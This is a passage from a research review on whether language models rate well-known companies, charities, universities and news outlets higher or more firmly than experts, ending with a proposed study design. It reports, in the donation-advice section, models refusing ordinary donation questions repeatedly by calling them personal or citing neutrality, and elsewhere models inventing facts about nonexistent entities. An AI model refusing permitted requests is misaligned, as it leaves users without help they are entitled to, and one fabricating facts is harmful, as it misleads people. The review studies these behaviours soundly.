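DeepSeek-V3 shows the clearest pattern. On average, it gave its more common verdict 9.3 times out of ten for the largest companies and 8.4 times for the smallest. On the Bradley–Terry model's log-odds scale, those splits are about 2.6 and 1.6 away from neutral. A difference like this would spread familiar names toward both ends of a ranking. GPT-4.1's verdicts were not very firm, and their firmness hardly differed between large and small companies. For comparison, a model that tossed a coin would score about 0.25 on average, because ten tosses often don't split evenly.

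The researchers report statistically significant differences for four of the six models, all but GPT-4.1 and Mistral-24B. However, for each model they compared the highest-scoring group with the lowest-scoring one, which makes chance differences look more significant than they are. DeepSeek-V3's result would remain significant after correcting for this, but Llama 4 Scout's (p = 0.015) might not.

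### When a firm verdict is also a favorable one

Lee and colleagues' score would be just as high if a model firmly rejected every large company, so a high score doesn't show that models prefer these companies. Lee and colleagues nonetheless describe their result as a preference for large companies, and later work has repeated this. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (2026), for example, cites the study as showing that language models "favor large-cap stocks".

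*Your AI, On a Dial*, a follow-up on the same 427 companies, uses the signed score. Llama 4 Scout averaged +0.62 across the companies, a strong lean toward buying. Mistral-24B averaged −0.03, so its buy and sell verdicts nearly canceled out, even though the earlier study found that it leaned one way or the other on many individual companies.

For Llama 4 Scout, firmness and favor are hard to separate. Its average unsigned score in the first study was about 0.86. If it behaved the same way in both studies, roughly 86% of its total lean was toward buying, and a firmer verdict was usually a more favorable one. For Mistral-24B, a firmer verdict could about as easily be a firmer "sell". The follow-up doesn't break its scores down by company size, and it didn't test DeepSeek-V3, the model with the largest size effect. It is therefore still unknown whether DeepSeek-V3 favors large companies or is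 only more consistent about them. The original buy and sell counts would show which is true.

Lee and colleagues attribute the size pattern to a "popularity effect", in which models form stronger opinions about companies that appear more in their training data, but they did not count the companies' names in any training data. Industry could also explain part of the pattern. DeepSeek-V3's scores ranged from 0.63 for basic materials to 0.84 for technology, a difference about as large as the one between company sizes. Many of the largest American companies are technology companies, and the study doesn't adjust for industry.

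The range of companies is also narrow. The researchers chose companies that had been in the S&P 500 for five years so that the models would recognize the names, and even the smallest group consists of large corporations. The trend could be much steeper among organizations that range from the Red Cross to a village food bank, but it could also take a different form, with models giving no judgment on the obscure ones.

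### Resistance to new evidence

A verdict can also be firm if new evidence doesn't change it. Lee and colleagues tested this by giving the models more evidence against their usual verdict than for it. When all the evidence opposed that verdict, the models nearly always changed their answer. When a minority of it supported the verdict, such as two reasons out of five, they changed much less often, and the models with the highest scores changed least. In a related test with opposing investment strategies, most models switched less than 60% of the time even when the opposing reasons predicted a price change three times as large.

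Token probabilities showed a similar contrast between two models. When the evidence was balanced, DeepSeek-V3 was close to certain of its answer and GPT-4.1 was very uncertain. When there was more evidence against the model's usual verdict, DeepSeek-V3 became much less certain, while GPT-4.1 became more certain and tended to give the answer that most of the evidence supported.

The test of resistance used only the group of companies on which each model was firmest, so it can't show whether models' judgments of small companies are easier to change. *The Analyst in the Prompt* (2026) provides some evidence from an audit of twelve models, which measured how much a role assigned in the prompt affects a model's analysis of company filings. After two attempts to remove this influence, the part that remained was about two to four times as large for small companies as for large ones. Models' judgments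 of small companies may therefore be easier to sway, at least by irrelevant features of a prompt.

### "Confidence" that mostly measures favor

Dimino, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Representation Bias for Investment Decisions in Open-Source Large Language Models*, report that four Qwen models are more confident about larger companies. Their measure appears to capture which way a model's verdict goes but not how firm it is, which makes it almost the reverse of Lee and colleagues' score.

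The researchers asked which of two companies is the better investment, in both orders, and required a stock ticker as the answer. They calculated each company's share of the probability:

P(A) = e^(ℓ_A) / (e^(ℓ_A) + e^(ℓ_B))

Here ℓ_A is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to A's ticker. If the model gives one ticker a probability of 0.6 and the other 0.2, their values are 0.75 and 0.25. The researchers averaged each company's values over all its comparisons and called the result the model's confidence in that company.

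If a company's average includes the comparisons it lost, as the formulas suggest, the average is closer to a win rate than to a measure of firmness. A company would average 0.5 if the model picked it with 90% probability against half its rivals and 10% against the other half, or if the probability were 50% every time. A high average does mean that the model tends to pick the company over its rivals.

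Market capitalization correlated with this average at 0.45 to 0.50 in the four models. This is more direct evidence of a preference for large companies than Lee and colleagues' result, but a few giant companies may account for much of it. For Qwen3-8B, the ordinary correlation was 0.48, while the rank correlation, which limits the influence of extreme values, was only 0.24. The sample was also small. The researchers mostly describe it as about 150 companies, but the margins of error imply that only about 100 had usable figures for size.

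The preference may be justified, and it may have causes other than fame. Free cash flow, the money a business has left after its spending, correlated with the average at 0.49 to 0.51, slightly more strongly than size did in all four models. An investor could reasonably prefer companies with more of it. The answer format may also contribute, because the models had to answer with a ticker, and a ticker that appears often in training text may be easier for a model to produce, whatever it has learned about the company.

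Dimino and colleagues also asked models which company was the better investment on each of nine criteria, including growth, dividends and risk. The averages varied most between criteria for technology companies, although many of these are very well known. A fast-growing company that pays no dividend should do well on growth and badly on dividends, and a model needs to have learned something about the company to answer the two questions differently, so the variation doesn't mean the models were unsure.

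### Which companies' finances do models know?

A firmer verdict on a famous organization is reasonable if the model has more accurate information about it. Early evidence for this came from Kandpal and colleagues (2023) and Mallen and colleagues (2023). *Popular but Wrong* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2025) summarizes these studies as showing that models are more likely to answer a question correctly when the knowledge it requires appears more often in the training text.

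Shah, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Reported Cutoff*, tested this for companies. They had 197,011 annual revenue figures for 17,621 companies listed in the United States between 1980 and 2022. For each figure, they asked a model for the company's revenue that year. They counted an answer as right if it was within 10% of the true figure and as a hallucination if it was further off. The model could also give no figure. The table shows how much the odds of each outcome change when a company is ten times as large.

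| Model | Odds of a right figure | Odds of a wrong figure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | × 2.9 | × 1.8 |
| Llama-3-70B | × 2.7 | × 1.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | × 3.6 | × 1.7 |
| GPT-4o | × 2.5 | × 1.1 |

For instance, if Llama-3-70B gave the correct revenue for 20% of companies of a certain size, it would do so for about 41% of companies ten times as large. Models also gave more wrong figures for large companies, because they less often declined to answer. But right answers increased faster than wrong ones, so the revenue figures models give are more likely to be right, on average, for large companies. This greater accuracy partly justifies answering more often about them.

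Knowledge also varied greatly by year. Llama-3-70B gave the right 2017 figure for 54% of companies, but the right 1995 figure for only 6%. Years with more right answers also tended to have more wrong ones.

Size is only a rough indicator of fame, but Shah and colleagues also used a closer one, the number of people who held a company's shares on the trading app Robinhood. A one-standard-deviation increase in this number raised the odds of a right answer by 11% for Llama-3-70B and 77% for GPT-4o mini. Shah and colleagues analyzed each characteristic separately, so their results don't separate the effect of popularity from that of size.

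### How "don't know" can look like a low rating

Shah and colleagues also ran a small test of whether these gaps affect recommendations. They had GPT-4o recall the revenues of 2,751 companies, forecast the next year's, and then answer "buy", "sell" or "don't have enough knowledge". They describe their analysis as the same kind of regression as before, which models odds. However, the coefficients for the three answers add up the way percentages would, so they make more sense as changes in each answer's share. On that reading, they imply the following answers for two sizes of company:

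| Answer | Company worth $1 billion | Company worth $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Not enough knowledge | 89% | 76% |
| Buy | 10% | 25% |
| Sell | 1% | About 0% |

The larger company gets 2.5 times as many "buy" recommendations, but most of this difference comes from how often the model gives any recommendation, since it almost never outputs "sell" for either company. A researcher who counted only the "buy" answers would conclude that the model rates large companies much more highly. Refusals to give donation advice could distort a ranking of charities in the same way.

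Researchers could avoid this by reporting refusal rates separately for famous and obscure organizations. Forcing the model to choose removes the refusals, but it can replace a "don't know" answer with an arbitrary choice that looks like an opinion.

### Obscure and nonexistent names

*Beyond Questions* uses a more open-ended test of willingness to answer. It asks models to list every fact they know about an entity and explicitly tells them to return nothing if they don't know the entity. It then checks the statements against Wikipedia and other web pages. Precision is the share of a model's statements that these pages support, and recall is the share of the pages' facts that the model produced.

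| | Least popular 62% | Middle group | Most popular 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, precision | 76% | 75% | 79% |
| GPT-5.4, recall | 24% | 29% | 39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, precision | 51% | 51% | 63% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, recall | 26% | 28% | 36% |

GPT-5.4 produced fewer facts about obscure entities than about popular ones, but those facts were almost as reliable. It seems to produce fewer statements about entities it has learned less about. DeepSeek V3.2's statements were less reliable for obscure entities than for popular ones. The checking may explain part of that drop. Fewer web pages discuss an obscure entity, so a true statement about it is more likely to go unconfirmed.

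The test also includes 100 names of things that don't exist, such as the "Mediterranean Logistics Coordination Agency", for which the correct response is to list nothing. GPT-5.4 made up 213 facts about 22 of them, DeepSeek V3.2 made up 1,944 about 43, and Llama 4 Scout made up 617 about 91. A model that makes up facts like this might also give a firm rating to a charity that is absent from its training data, especially if the name suggests what the charity does.

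A model's willingness to answer can depend on its reasoning setting as well as on what it knows. Claude Opus 4.6 returned nothing for 90 of 500 entities at its lowest reasoning setting and for 15 at its highest. Recall was higher at the highest setting (31%, compared with 17%), but precision was lower (77%, compared with 85%). GPT-5.4 returned nothing for 32 of 100 people, compared with at most 16 of 100 entities of any other type, including organizations. The researchers suspect that its developer trained it to be cautious about people. If a model rarely answers questions about small charities, the cause could therefore be a setting or a policy as well as missing information.

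### Confidence in wrong answers

Ni and colleagues examined when models assign high token probabilities to wrong answers. They asked six models who directed certain films, who performed certain songs and where certain basketball players were born. They measured popularity by the number of Wikipedia language editions that cover an entity, and association by the number of Wikipedia articles that mention two entities together. The average confidence in wrong answers was 0.765, where 1 means complete certainty.

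Models tended to give wrong answers about films and songs higher probabilities when Wikipedia often mentioned the answer together with the subject of the question. After adjustment for popularity, the correlations ranged from 0.14 to 0.66. For the same questions, correlations with the subject's popularity were much weaker, between about −0.01 and 0.11. The link with joint mentions disappeared for basketball players, who rarely appear in the same article as their birthplace.

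When someone asks a model to score a charity, the charity is the subject of the question and "effective" or "wasteful" is the answer. If ratings work like these factual questions, a model's confidence that a charity is effective depends less on the charity's fame than on how often the training data calls it effective.

Ni and colleagues' other main finding, that models tend to replace the right answer with a more popular one, is less consistent. It fits the basketball results, where ChatGPT often named a better-known city. But its wrong answers about films were typically less popular than the right ones, with a median of 5 Wikipedia editions compared with 21.

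### More famous options in multiple-choice questions

In a pairwise comparison, the organization is a possible answer rather than the subject of the question. Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, tested this case with factual multiple-choice questions. They kept each question and its correct answer the same and varied the popularity of the wrong options, measured by Wikipedia page views.

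They found that confidence stayed between 0.54 and 0.59 whether the chosen option was obscure or famous, while accuracy fell from 45% for obscure choices to 3% for famous ones. Much of this apparently severe overconfidence about famous names comes from the test's design. Most of the right answers were obscure, and several versions of the test deliberately made the wrong options more famous than the right one. A famous choice was therefore nearly always wrong, regardless of why the model chose it. The models also assigned about the same probability to famous choices as to obscure ones, which is some evidence against the idea that fame simply makes them more confident.

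Comparing accuracy on the same questions with different wrong options avoids this problem.

| Model | Wrong options all more famous | Wrong options all less famous |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 45.5% | 44.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.0% | 41.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.7% | 67.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.4% | 64.6% |

When the wrong options were more famous, accuracy fell by about nine percentage points for the two leading models but did not fall for the two small ones. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that some world-famous names are easy to rule out because they are unrelated to the question. That could hide a tendency of the small models to choose famous names, but it doesn't explain why the larger models' accuracy fell more.

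When "none of the above" was the correct answer, models chose it 11% of the time and the most famous option 34% of the time. A model comparing two charities may similarly choose the more famous one when there is no good reason to choose either.

### Internal signs that a model recognizes a name

Some of this behavior may come from a mechanism that detects familiar names. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into simpler components. They found components that indicate whether the model recognizes an entity, such as an athlete or a film, as one it can recall facts about.

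The researchers found these components in a version of the model that had not yet been trained for conversation. Changing them also affected whether the chat version refused to answer. The researchers suggest that the later training made use of an existing mechanism. If so, whether a model answers "I don't know" depends partly on whether it recognizes the name.

This could help explain why models give more wrong revenue figures for large companies. A familiar name may make a model less likely to refuse, even when it lacks the figure. Ferrando and colleagues studied factual recall, so it remains untested whether recognition also makes a model's ratings of organizations firmer.

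## Observed rankings of charities, universities and companies

Researchers can separate the effect of an organization's name from that of its record by swapping or hiding the name. A ranking of real organizations combines the two effects, so a famous charity near the top may be there because of its record. The most informative cases are when a model chooses a less famous organization over a famous one, or recommends the same famous organization for very different purposes.

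### Stable preferences among 72 entities

The most detailed evidence on donation advice comes from Slama and colleagues. The five models they tested ranked entities by positive impact in much the same order whether they compared pairs or ranked a whole list. In separate queries, a simulated user who had just won $1,000 in the lottery asked which of two entities to give it to. The ranking from these answers correlated with the impact ranking at 0.94 to 0.98. When the prize was $100,000 and the models had to divide it among 36 of the entities, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91.

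The models' preferences are therefore stable and affect the advice a donor gets. They also don't reflect an arbitrary habit of ordering names. The same models could sort the entities alphabetically almost without error, and that order had almost no relation to their preferences (0.06 to 0.09).

But stability doesn't show what causes the rankings. A model that ranked entities by fame would be as consistent as one that ranked them by cost-effectiveness, because neither property changes between questions. The donation question is also close to a rewording of the impact question, so a high correlation between their answers is unsurprising.

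Slama and colleagues chose the 72 entities to cover a range of topics and balanced them by type of work. They don't publish the list, name the models or report how well known each entity is. Anyone with the list could use page views or name counts to check whether the models prefer famous entities. The researchers think their results "likely reflect learned associations from training data". Those associations could include fame, praise and an evaluator's verdict.

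In one version of the donation experiment, the researchers left out the prompting techniques that suppress refusals and counted how many attempts each question took to get a valid answer. All five models refused more often when the question involved entities they ranked low, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83. One model refused 1.3 million times, and more than a third of its questions still had no valid answer after 100 attempts.

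Three of the models described the choice as personal in 51% to 61% of their refusals about the quarter of entities they liked least, and appealed to neutrality in another 27% to 30%. At most about a fifth of these refusals were for any other reason, including ignorance. Neutrality accounted for only 1% to 2% of refusals about the best-liked quarter. If the low-ranked entities were mostly obscure, the models might be expected to say more often that they didn't know enough about them, so this suggests that the bottom of the ranking contains more controversial entities than unknown ones. The evidence is weak because a model's stated reason may not be its real one, and the language model that sorted the refusals had no category for lack of knowledge.

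### Which charities chatbots name

Informal tests of chatbots, which do name the charities, give evidence both for and against the idea that fame raises a charity's rank. In the hour-long test of ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, the chatbots reliably named the Against Malaria Foundation. Few members of the public have heard of it, so a model that listed only the most famous charities would have left it out. But the chatbots answered the question about Africa with a list of the largest non-profits.

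With only six questions and subjective scores, small differences mean little. The largest difference was for "how can i help animals", where answers averaged 1.3 out of 5 because they concentrated on pets, wildlife and sponsoring individual animals and barely mentioned farmed animals. When asked why, all three chatbots gave figures on the scale of farming and cited relevant sources. They had access to this information, through training or a web search, but the original question hadn't prompted them to use it. A chatbot can therefore omit a charity that it could make a good case for.

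In May 2026, another writer asked ten configurations of seven leading models, "If you had some money to give away, where would you give it?" Eight of the ten answers put cost-effective global health programs first. Seven of the answers drew on principles or organizations from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to help others. The answers to a second question, about the most moral jobs, were even closer to the movement's views, but that question was not about judging organizations.

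The writer later warned that the results depended more on wording than it first appeared. A relative who gives mainly to local and Catholic charities asked the free versions of three chatbots the question in her own words, and their answers drew less on effective altruism. When another person described taking a child to the hospital, realizing that other parents had fewer options, and wanting to help, Gemini's answers in a couple of attempts contained nothing resembling effective altruist ideas.

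That person also suggested an explanation. Most people who write about giving already have a cause in mind, such as a disease that affected their family. Effective altruists write much of the text about where to give when no cause is specified, so a model that repeats the most common answer in that text will sound like an effective altruist.

If this is right, frequency does influence a charity's ranking, but only frequency in text about the question being asked. The Against Malaria Foundation could be rare in the training data as a whole and still be one of the most common names in discussions of where best to donate. A researcher who compared total name counts with the models' recommendations would then find a weak relationship and might wrongly conclude that frequency doesn't matter.

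### Rating every charity

These tests use charities that people have written about. Charity Navigator's database contains 99,171 health charities and lists the Against Malaria Foundation alongside Mini Magic Therapy Horses and Natural Family Planning of Nebraska. In 2024, Rethink Priorities considered whether language models could rate such charities by impact and advised Charity Navigator against using them for this.

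Rethink Priorities recommended that Charity Navigator offer a short, curated list of highly effective charities instead of a database that rated charities' cost-effectiveness. One reason was that the standardized data available for every charity, such as tax forms, is too limited to judge cost-effectiveness. Someone would have to collect more from the charities' own websites, then write and test a set of indicators, perhaps separately for each cause. Charity Navigator had about one full-time worker to develop the whole database. Rethink Priorities expected that a version built with that staffing would rely on oversimplified indicators and misclassify many charities, some of which would lose donations.

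Models have improved greatly since then, and collecting text from thousands of websites now takes much less work. But even a better model can't determine what a charity achieves per dollar from documents that don't contain the relevant facts. A model asked to rate a little-known charity will often have little information beyond the charity's name, its stated purpose and its own description of its work.

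### Universities and brands

Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues tested recommendations on a much larger scale in *Are They Playing Favourites?*. They put 4,140 questions to Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, with 207 questions on each of 20 topics, including universities and vegetables. The questions for each topic were written for nine kinds of user, such as people on a budget or concerned about their health. They extracted up to five recommendations from each answer and counted how often each name appeared.

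On average across all topics, DeepSeek's favorite appeared in 61% of its answers, GPT's in 65% and Gemini's in 70%. The table shows the favorites for five topics.

| Topic | Gemini | GPT | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | Stanford (85%) | Stanford (64%) | Stanford (48%) |
| Smartphones | Samsung (91%) | Samsung (97%) | Samsung (100%) |
| Running shoes | Brooks (70%) | Nike (86%) | Nike (73%) |
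| Airlines | Qatar (41%) | Emirates, Singapore Airlines (50%) | Emirates, Singapore Airlines (50%) |
| Cities for a weekend trip | Asheville (31%) | Portland (28%) | Paris (51%) |

Rienecker and colleagues suggest that models favor names that are frequent and authoritative in their training data, but they did not count any names. Total frequency doesn't explain some of the favorites. Training text must mention New York far more often than Asheville, a small city in North Carolina. Brooks is much less famous than Nike. American airlines presumably appear in English text more than Qatar Airways does, yet none of them is a favorite. All three choices make more sense if models favor names that are common in text about the topic, such as articles on weekend trips, or if they have simply learned what suits the user.

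Stanford is a more plausible example of a general effect of fame. Gemini recommended it in 85% of its answers about universities, so it must have recommended Stanford to at least eight of the nine kinds of user. The questions include one about research parks, where Stanford is an obvious answer, but also one about programs for managing stress. One university is unlikely to be among the five best choices for nearly every need. However, Gemini could also have given these answers because it had learned a great deal about Stanford and little about other universities' stress programs.

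The models also strongly favored American universities. The researchers measured this with the logarithm of an odds ratio, where zero means that a model recommends American and other universities equally often. The averages were 2.46 for Gemini, 1.97 for GPT and 2.11 for DeepSeek, or odds of about 12, 7 and 8 to 1. A Chinese company developed DeepSeek, so a bias toward the developer's country can't explain its result. English-language training text might explain it, since much of that text is American.

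Zero is a questionable standard for fairness, though, because an expert listing the world's strongest universities would also name many American ones, and Stanford is near the top of most such lists. Rienecker and colleagues did not compare the recommendations with any expert ranking, so their results show how concentrated and how American the recommendations are, but not how far they depart from merit.

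### When expert rankings also reward fame

Some expert university rankings count reputation as part of merit, so a comparison with them wouldn't fully solve this problem. In *UniRank* (2026), a language model estimates a university's place in the Times Higher Education ranking from research statistics, without seeing the university's name. It placed Yale at around 290 to 330, while Yale's actual rank was 10.

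The researchers attribute the entire error to Yale's reputation, which the statistics don't capture. That is probably too strong, since the statistics don't capture teaching either. Errors in the data can produce a similar gap. The system compared the University of Michigan, which ranks 23rd, with universities near 1,000th place because the figures it received for Michigan's research were implausibly low. Still, if reputation accounts for even part of Yale's rank, a model that favors famous universities will agree more closely with the experts because of that bias.

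Fame and research quality are also hard to separate among universities. *From academic to media capital* compares the research performance of 1,220 universities with the attention they get on Wikipedia. In this 2023 study, countries whose universities perform well in research also tend to have universities that attract attention. Universities that specialize in engineering, mathematics and physics get slightly less attention than others. These universities could make a useful test, because a model that rates by fame should rate a strong technical university lower than its research deserves.

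### Stock recommendations

Zhi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation*, found that investment recommendations are heavily concentrated on a few companies. They put 16,200 requests for advice to each of seven models, five times each. The requests varied in details such as the budget, the investor's tolerance for risk and the state of the market. Every model had Microsoft among its top three stocks by amount invested, and six of the seven had Apple in their top two. Qwen-Plus put 32% of its stock investments into Apple. GPT-4o named 3.5 stocks per answer on average, and about 83% of its answers included Microsoft.

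The researchers summarized the concentration with the Gini index, which economists use to measure inequality of income. With the recommended products sorted from the least to the most recommended, it is

G = Σ (2i − n − 1) · x_i / (n · Σ x_i)

where x_i is the number of recommendations for product i and n is the number of different products that the model ever recommended. If every product gets the same number, G is 0. If nearly all the recommendations go to one of many products, G is close to 1. The average for stocks was 0.94, or 0.95 when the researchers used the amount of money instead of the number of recommendations.

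The Gini index used for these figures is a poor measure of favoritism toward famous companies because it ignores every company that a model never recommends. Suppose a model recommends only Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, 100 times each. Its Gini index is 0, which suggests no bias. If it also recommends 97 little-known companies once each, the index rises to 0.73, even though the model now favors famous companies less. The number of different stocks recommended ranged from 278 for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 2,961 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the models' scores aren't easy to compare.

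High concentration also isn't necessarily a mistake. A fund that holds every company in proportion to its market value puts a large share of its money into a few very large companies, and many experts recommend such funds. Zhi and colleagues conclude that the models favor companies with more media exposure over those with solid businesses, but they measured neither, and Apple and Microsoft have both.

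Llama-3.1-405B was an exception in showing no preference for Apple. Fame doesn't easily explain this, because the model's training text presumably mentions Apple about as often as the other models' does. Later training or differences in how models interpret the request could be responsible. Four prompting techniques that asked the models to be fair lowered the index for money by an average of only 0.02.

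An earlier study, *Are LLMs Rational Investors?* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2024), found almost no relationship between company size and models' judgments. The study sampled 600 companies from the Chinese stock market, 200 each from the top, middle and bottom by market value, inserted each company's name into the same news items, and had 23 models score the news. In every model, the correlation between a company's score and its market value was below 0.1, so size accounted for less than 1% of the variation in the ranks. Including companies from both ends of the market should have made any effect of size easier to detect.

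This seems to conflict with Dimino and colleagues' finding that models tend to prefer larger companies as investments. The most likely reason is that Zhou and colleagues gave the models a news item to judge, while Dimino and colleagues gave them only the companies' identities. A model given relevant information does not need to rely as much on what it has learned about the name. The two studies also used different models and markets, and most of the models are now far out of date.

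In the Chinese test, changing the company name still changed most models' scores for the same news, and some models showed clear differences between industries. FinQwen, a model trained on financial text, consistently gave lower scores to steel companies and banks. A large bank's name can therefore lower a score because of its industry, an effect that a simple comparison of fame and ratings would miss.

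### News outlets and scientific journals

The study that comes closest to a test with name counts is about sources of information. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models compare news outlets, scientific journals and conferences, and online shops. The models first compared the names directly, then chose between two articles or products with equivalent content but different sources.

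The models' preferences among news outlets were strong. If a model always followed a strict ranking of 20 outlets, their win rates would be spread evenly from 0% to 100%, with a standard deviation of about 30 percentage points. When GPT-4.1-Mini compared outlets directly, the standard deviation was 29. It fell to 18 when the model chose between equivalent articles, so the outlet's name still mattered but the ranking was less consistent. Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest model, had a standard deviation of only about 7 in the direct comparison. The larger models also tended to agree on which outlets were better, perhaps because they trained on many of the same web pages.

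The same name could help or hurt depending on the subject. Models chose a paper labeled as coming from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the topic was health, but only 19% of the time when it was computer vision. The journal is equally famous in both cases, so its name must carry information about what the journal is good at, as the names Brooks and Asheville seem to do for running shoes and weekend trips.

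Khan and colleagues also tested whether models treat popularity itself as a sign of quality. They replaced the outlets' names with their follower counts on the social network X. Some models preferred outlets with more followers, and others preferred fewer. GPT-4.1-Mini favored fewer followers when comparing outlets directly but more followers when choosing between articles.

By contrast, *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) reports that when two sources gave conflicting facts, all the models it tested tended to favor the more popular one, as measured by a newspaper's circulation or a social media account's number of followers. The two results are compatible if the preference for fewer followers mostly appears when a prompt asks for a direct comparison. That preference may not be a reasoned distrust of popularity, because the models in Khan and colleagues' study also responded differently to an outlet's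 age depending on whether the prompt gave the founding year or the number of years since. Neither study's follower test measures the effect of name frequency, because the prompts give a popularity figure and no name.

With real articles, the outlet's name had a large influence. Khan and colleagues gave the models three articles on each of 3,855 news events, one from a left-leaning outlet, one from a centrist outlet and one from a right-leaning outlet. Swapping the outlets' labels changed which articles the models chose. Telling the models not to favor any outlet made little difference and sometimes strengthened their preference for left-leaning and centrist sources.

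### Name counts and expert ratings

Khan and colleagues then checked whether the training data could explain these preferences. For each outlet, they counted how many documents in ten open text collections contain both its name and the phrase "journalistic standards". The counts did not explain the rankings. Fox News ranked low even though it appeared with the phrase more often than CNN and the BBC, which ranked high.

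This is evidence against a simple rule that more mentions produce a higher rating. But the researchers counted only documents with that phrase, so an outlet's total number of mentions could still matter. They also counted articles that accuse an outlet of violating journalistic standards the same way as articles that praise it. Ceron and colleagues' work on political issues suggests that the balance of praise and criticism could matter more than the total, in which case a much-criticized outlet would rank low despite a high count.

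News outlets suit this question because their popularity and quality are easier to separate than those of universities. Yamaya et al. (2020) combined the web traffic of 19,298 Americans with 3,765 ratings of news sites by journalists at NewsGuard, a company that assesses the credibility of such sites, and found no association between a site's page views and its journalistic quality. In that sample, a model that rated sites only by popularity would agree with NewsGuard's journalists no more often than chance.

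Actual models do much better. *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025) reports that three models identified 85% to 97% of the sites that NewsGuard considers unreliable. Among 977 sites rated by Media Bias/Fact Check, another rating service, the models classified over 90% of the low-credibility sites as unreliable and over 90% of the high-credibility sites as reliable, but they had more trouble with sites in between. Popularity alone is therefore unlikely to explain their judgments. They may have learned about the sites' accuracy from other text, or may be repeating the services' published verdicts, as chatbots may repeat GiveWell's.

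High agreement can also hide a problem with obscure outlets. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, audited nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta and found that the larger ones more often declined to rate an outlet for lack of information. If the unrated outlets are mostly obscure, a comparison that leaves them out tests the models mainly on the ones they have the most information about.

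No published study appears to combine model ratings, expert ratings and name counts for the same organizations. Khan and colleagues report model ratings and a kind of name count, but no expert ratings. The studies of news credibility include both kinds of ratings but lack name counts. Mozafari and colleagues have full counts of names, but their models rated popularity rather than merit. News outlets would be the easiest organizations for a study combining all three, because rating services have already assessed thousands of them and anyone can count their names in open training data.

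## Controlling for name frequency when comparing a model with experts

A researcher who has model ratings, expert ratings and name counts for the same organizations could test whether the model scores famous organizations higher than the experts' judgments justify. The researcher could also measure how much of the model's agreement with the experts remains after controlling for fame. It helps to keep these two results separate from the start because measurement errors distort them in different ways.

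### Choosing an effect to test and a sample

Each effect requires its own measurement, so the researcher should choose which effect to test before collecting ratings. A rating effect would appear in the average scores, and a confidence effect would appear in the spread of repeated answers. With a knowledge effect, scores would follow expert ratings more closely for famous organizations than for obscure ones.

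The sample should cover the whole range of both fame and quality. One option is a grid with three levels of fame, three levels of expert rating and 20 charities in each of the nine cells, or 180 in total. *Beyond Questions* similarly samples 200 entities from each of three popularity bands. The cell for famous, poorly rated charities is probably the hardest to fill, but it matters most, because a rating effect and a knowledge effect would produce different scores there.

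Filling the cells equally also makes fame and quality almost uncorrelated within the sample, so their effects are easier to separate. But the sample no longer resembles charities in general, so its raw correlations don't describe how a model would perform for a typical donor.

The list of organizations shouldn't come from the model's own answers, because it would leave out any organization the model never names. Malthouse, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations*, asked six models to recommend up to five brands in each of five categories, 40 times per model. They took their list of competing brands mainly from brand surveys and market-share data, so they could see that the models never recommended L.L.Bean for hiking jackets or Craftsman for cordless drills. They also added some brands that had appeared in trial runs, which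 tilts the list slightly toward brands that models favor.

### Measuring exposure and collecting ratings

If a model's training data is open, the researcher counts each name and its unambiguous aliases, then reads a random sample of the matches to estimate how many refer to the organization. If 30 of 50 sampled matches for "Target" refer to the retailer, 1 million matches imply about 600,000 mentions of it. The analysis should use the logarithm of the estimated count, because going from 100 mentions to 1,000 probably matters more than going from 100,000 to 100,900.

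For closed models, page views are a weak substitute for name frequency among rarely mentioned organizations. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) proposes measuring the share of 36 models that recognize a name. The name accounted for 56% of the variation in the results, and the choice of model for 9%. Invented names scored close to zero, except for descriptive titles of nonexistent papers. A charity called "Clean Water for Kenya" might therefore seem well known only because models can guess what it does. Recognition also reflects what models have learned about an organization, so controlling for it could remove part of the effect of that knowledge on their ratings.

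The researcher should vary the order and wording when collecting ratings. Lehmann and colleagues used 12 prompts per pair, half of which asked for the smaller item. They reduced the number of prompts by giving each item only two partners, one from the lower half of the true values and one from the upper half. With 180 charities, this method would require at most 360 pairs and 4,320 prompts, while testing every possible pair would require 193,320 prompts. Malthouse and colleagues turned off web search so that the answers came from training alone.

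A single overall score may hide useful differences. Lu, Luo and Yu (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?*, had GPT-4o referee 280 finance papers from 2024 conferences and compared its scores with later publication in the top three finance journals. Its overall scores clustered around 82 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 2.4. Its scores for correctness and clear writing predicted publication, each better than the overall score did. Its scores for originality and significance did not predict publication. A study of charities could likewise ask separately about finances, evidence and results.

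Lu and colleagues averaged four separate answers per paper. How much averaging helps depends on the model. In *Can Smaller Large Language Models Evaluate Research Quality?* (2025), averaging five scores per article raised Gemini's correlation with expert assessments by 8%, but raised the smaller model Gemma's by at most 2%, because Gemma's score for an article rarely changed between runs.

Measuring the spread takes more repeats than measuring the average. If the answers roughly follow a bell curve, a standard deviation estimated from 5 answers is typically off by about 35%, and one estimated from 40 answers by about 11%.

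### The regressions

A regression estimates how the model's score changes with each variable while the others stay the same. For the rating effect, it could take this form:

score = b₀ + b₁ · expert rating + b₂ · log₁₀(mentions) + b₃ · log₁₀(size) + b₄ · age + cause + error

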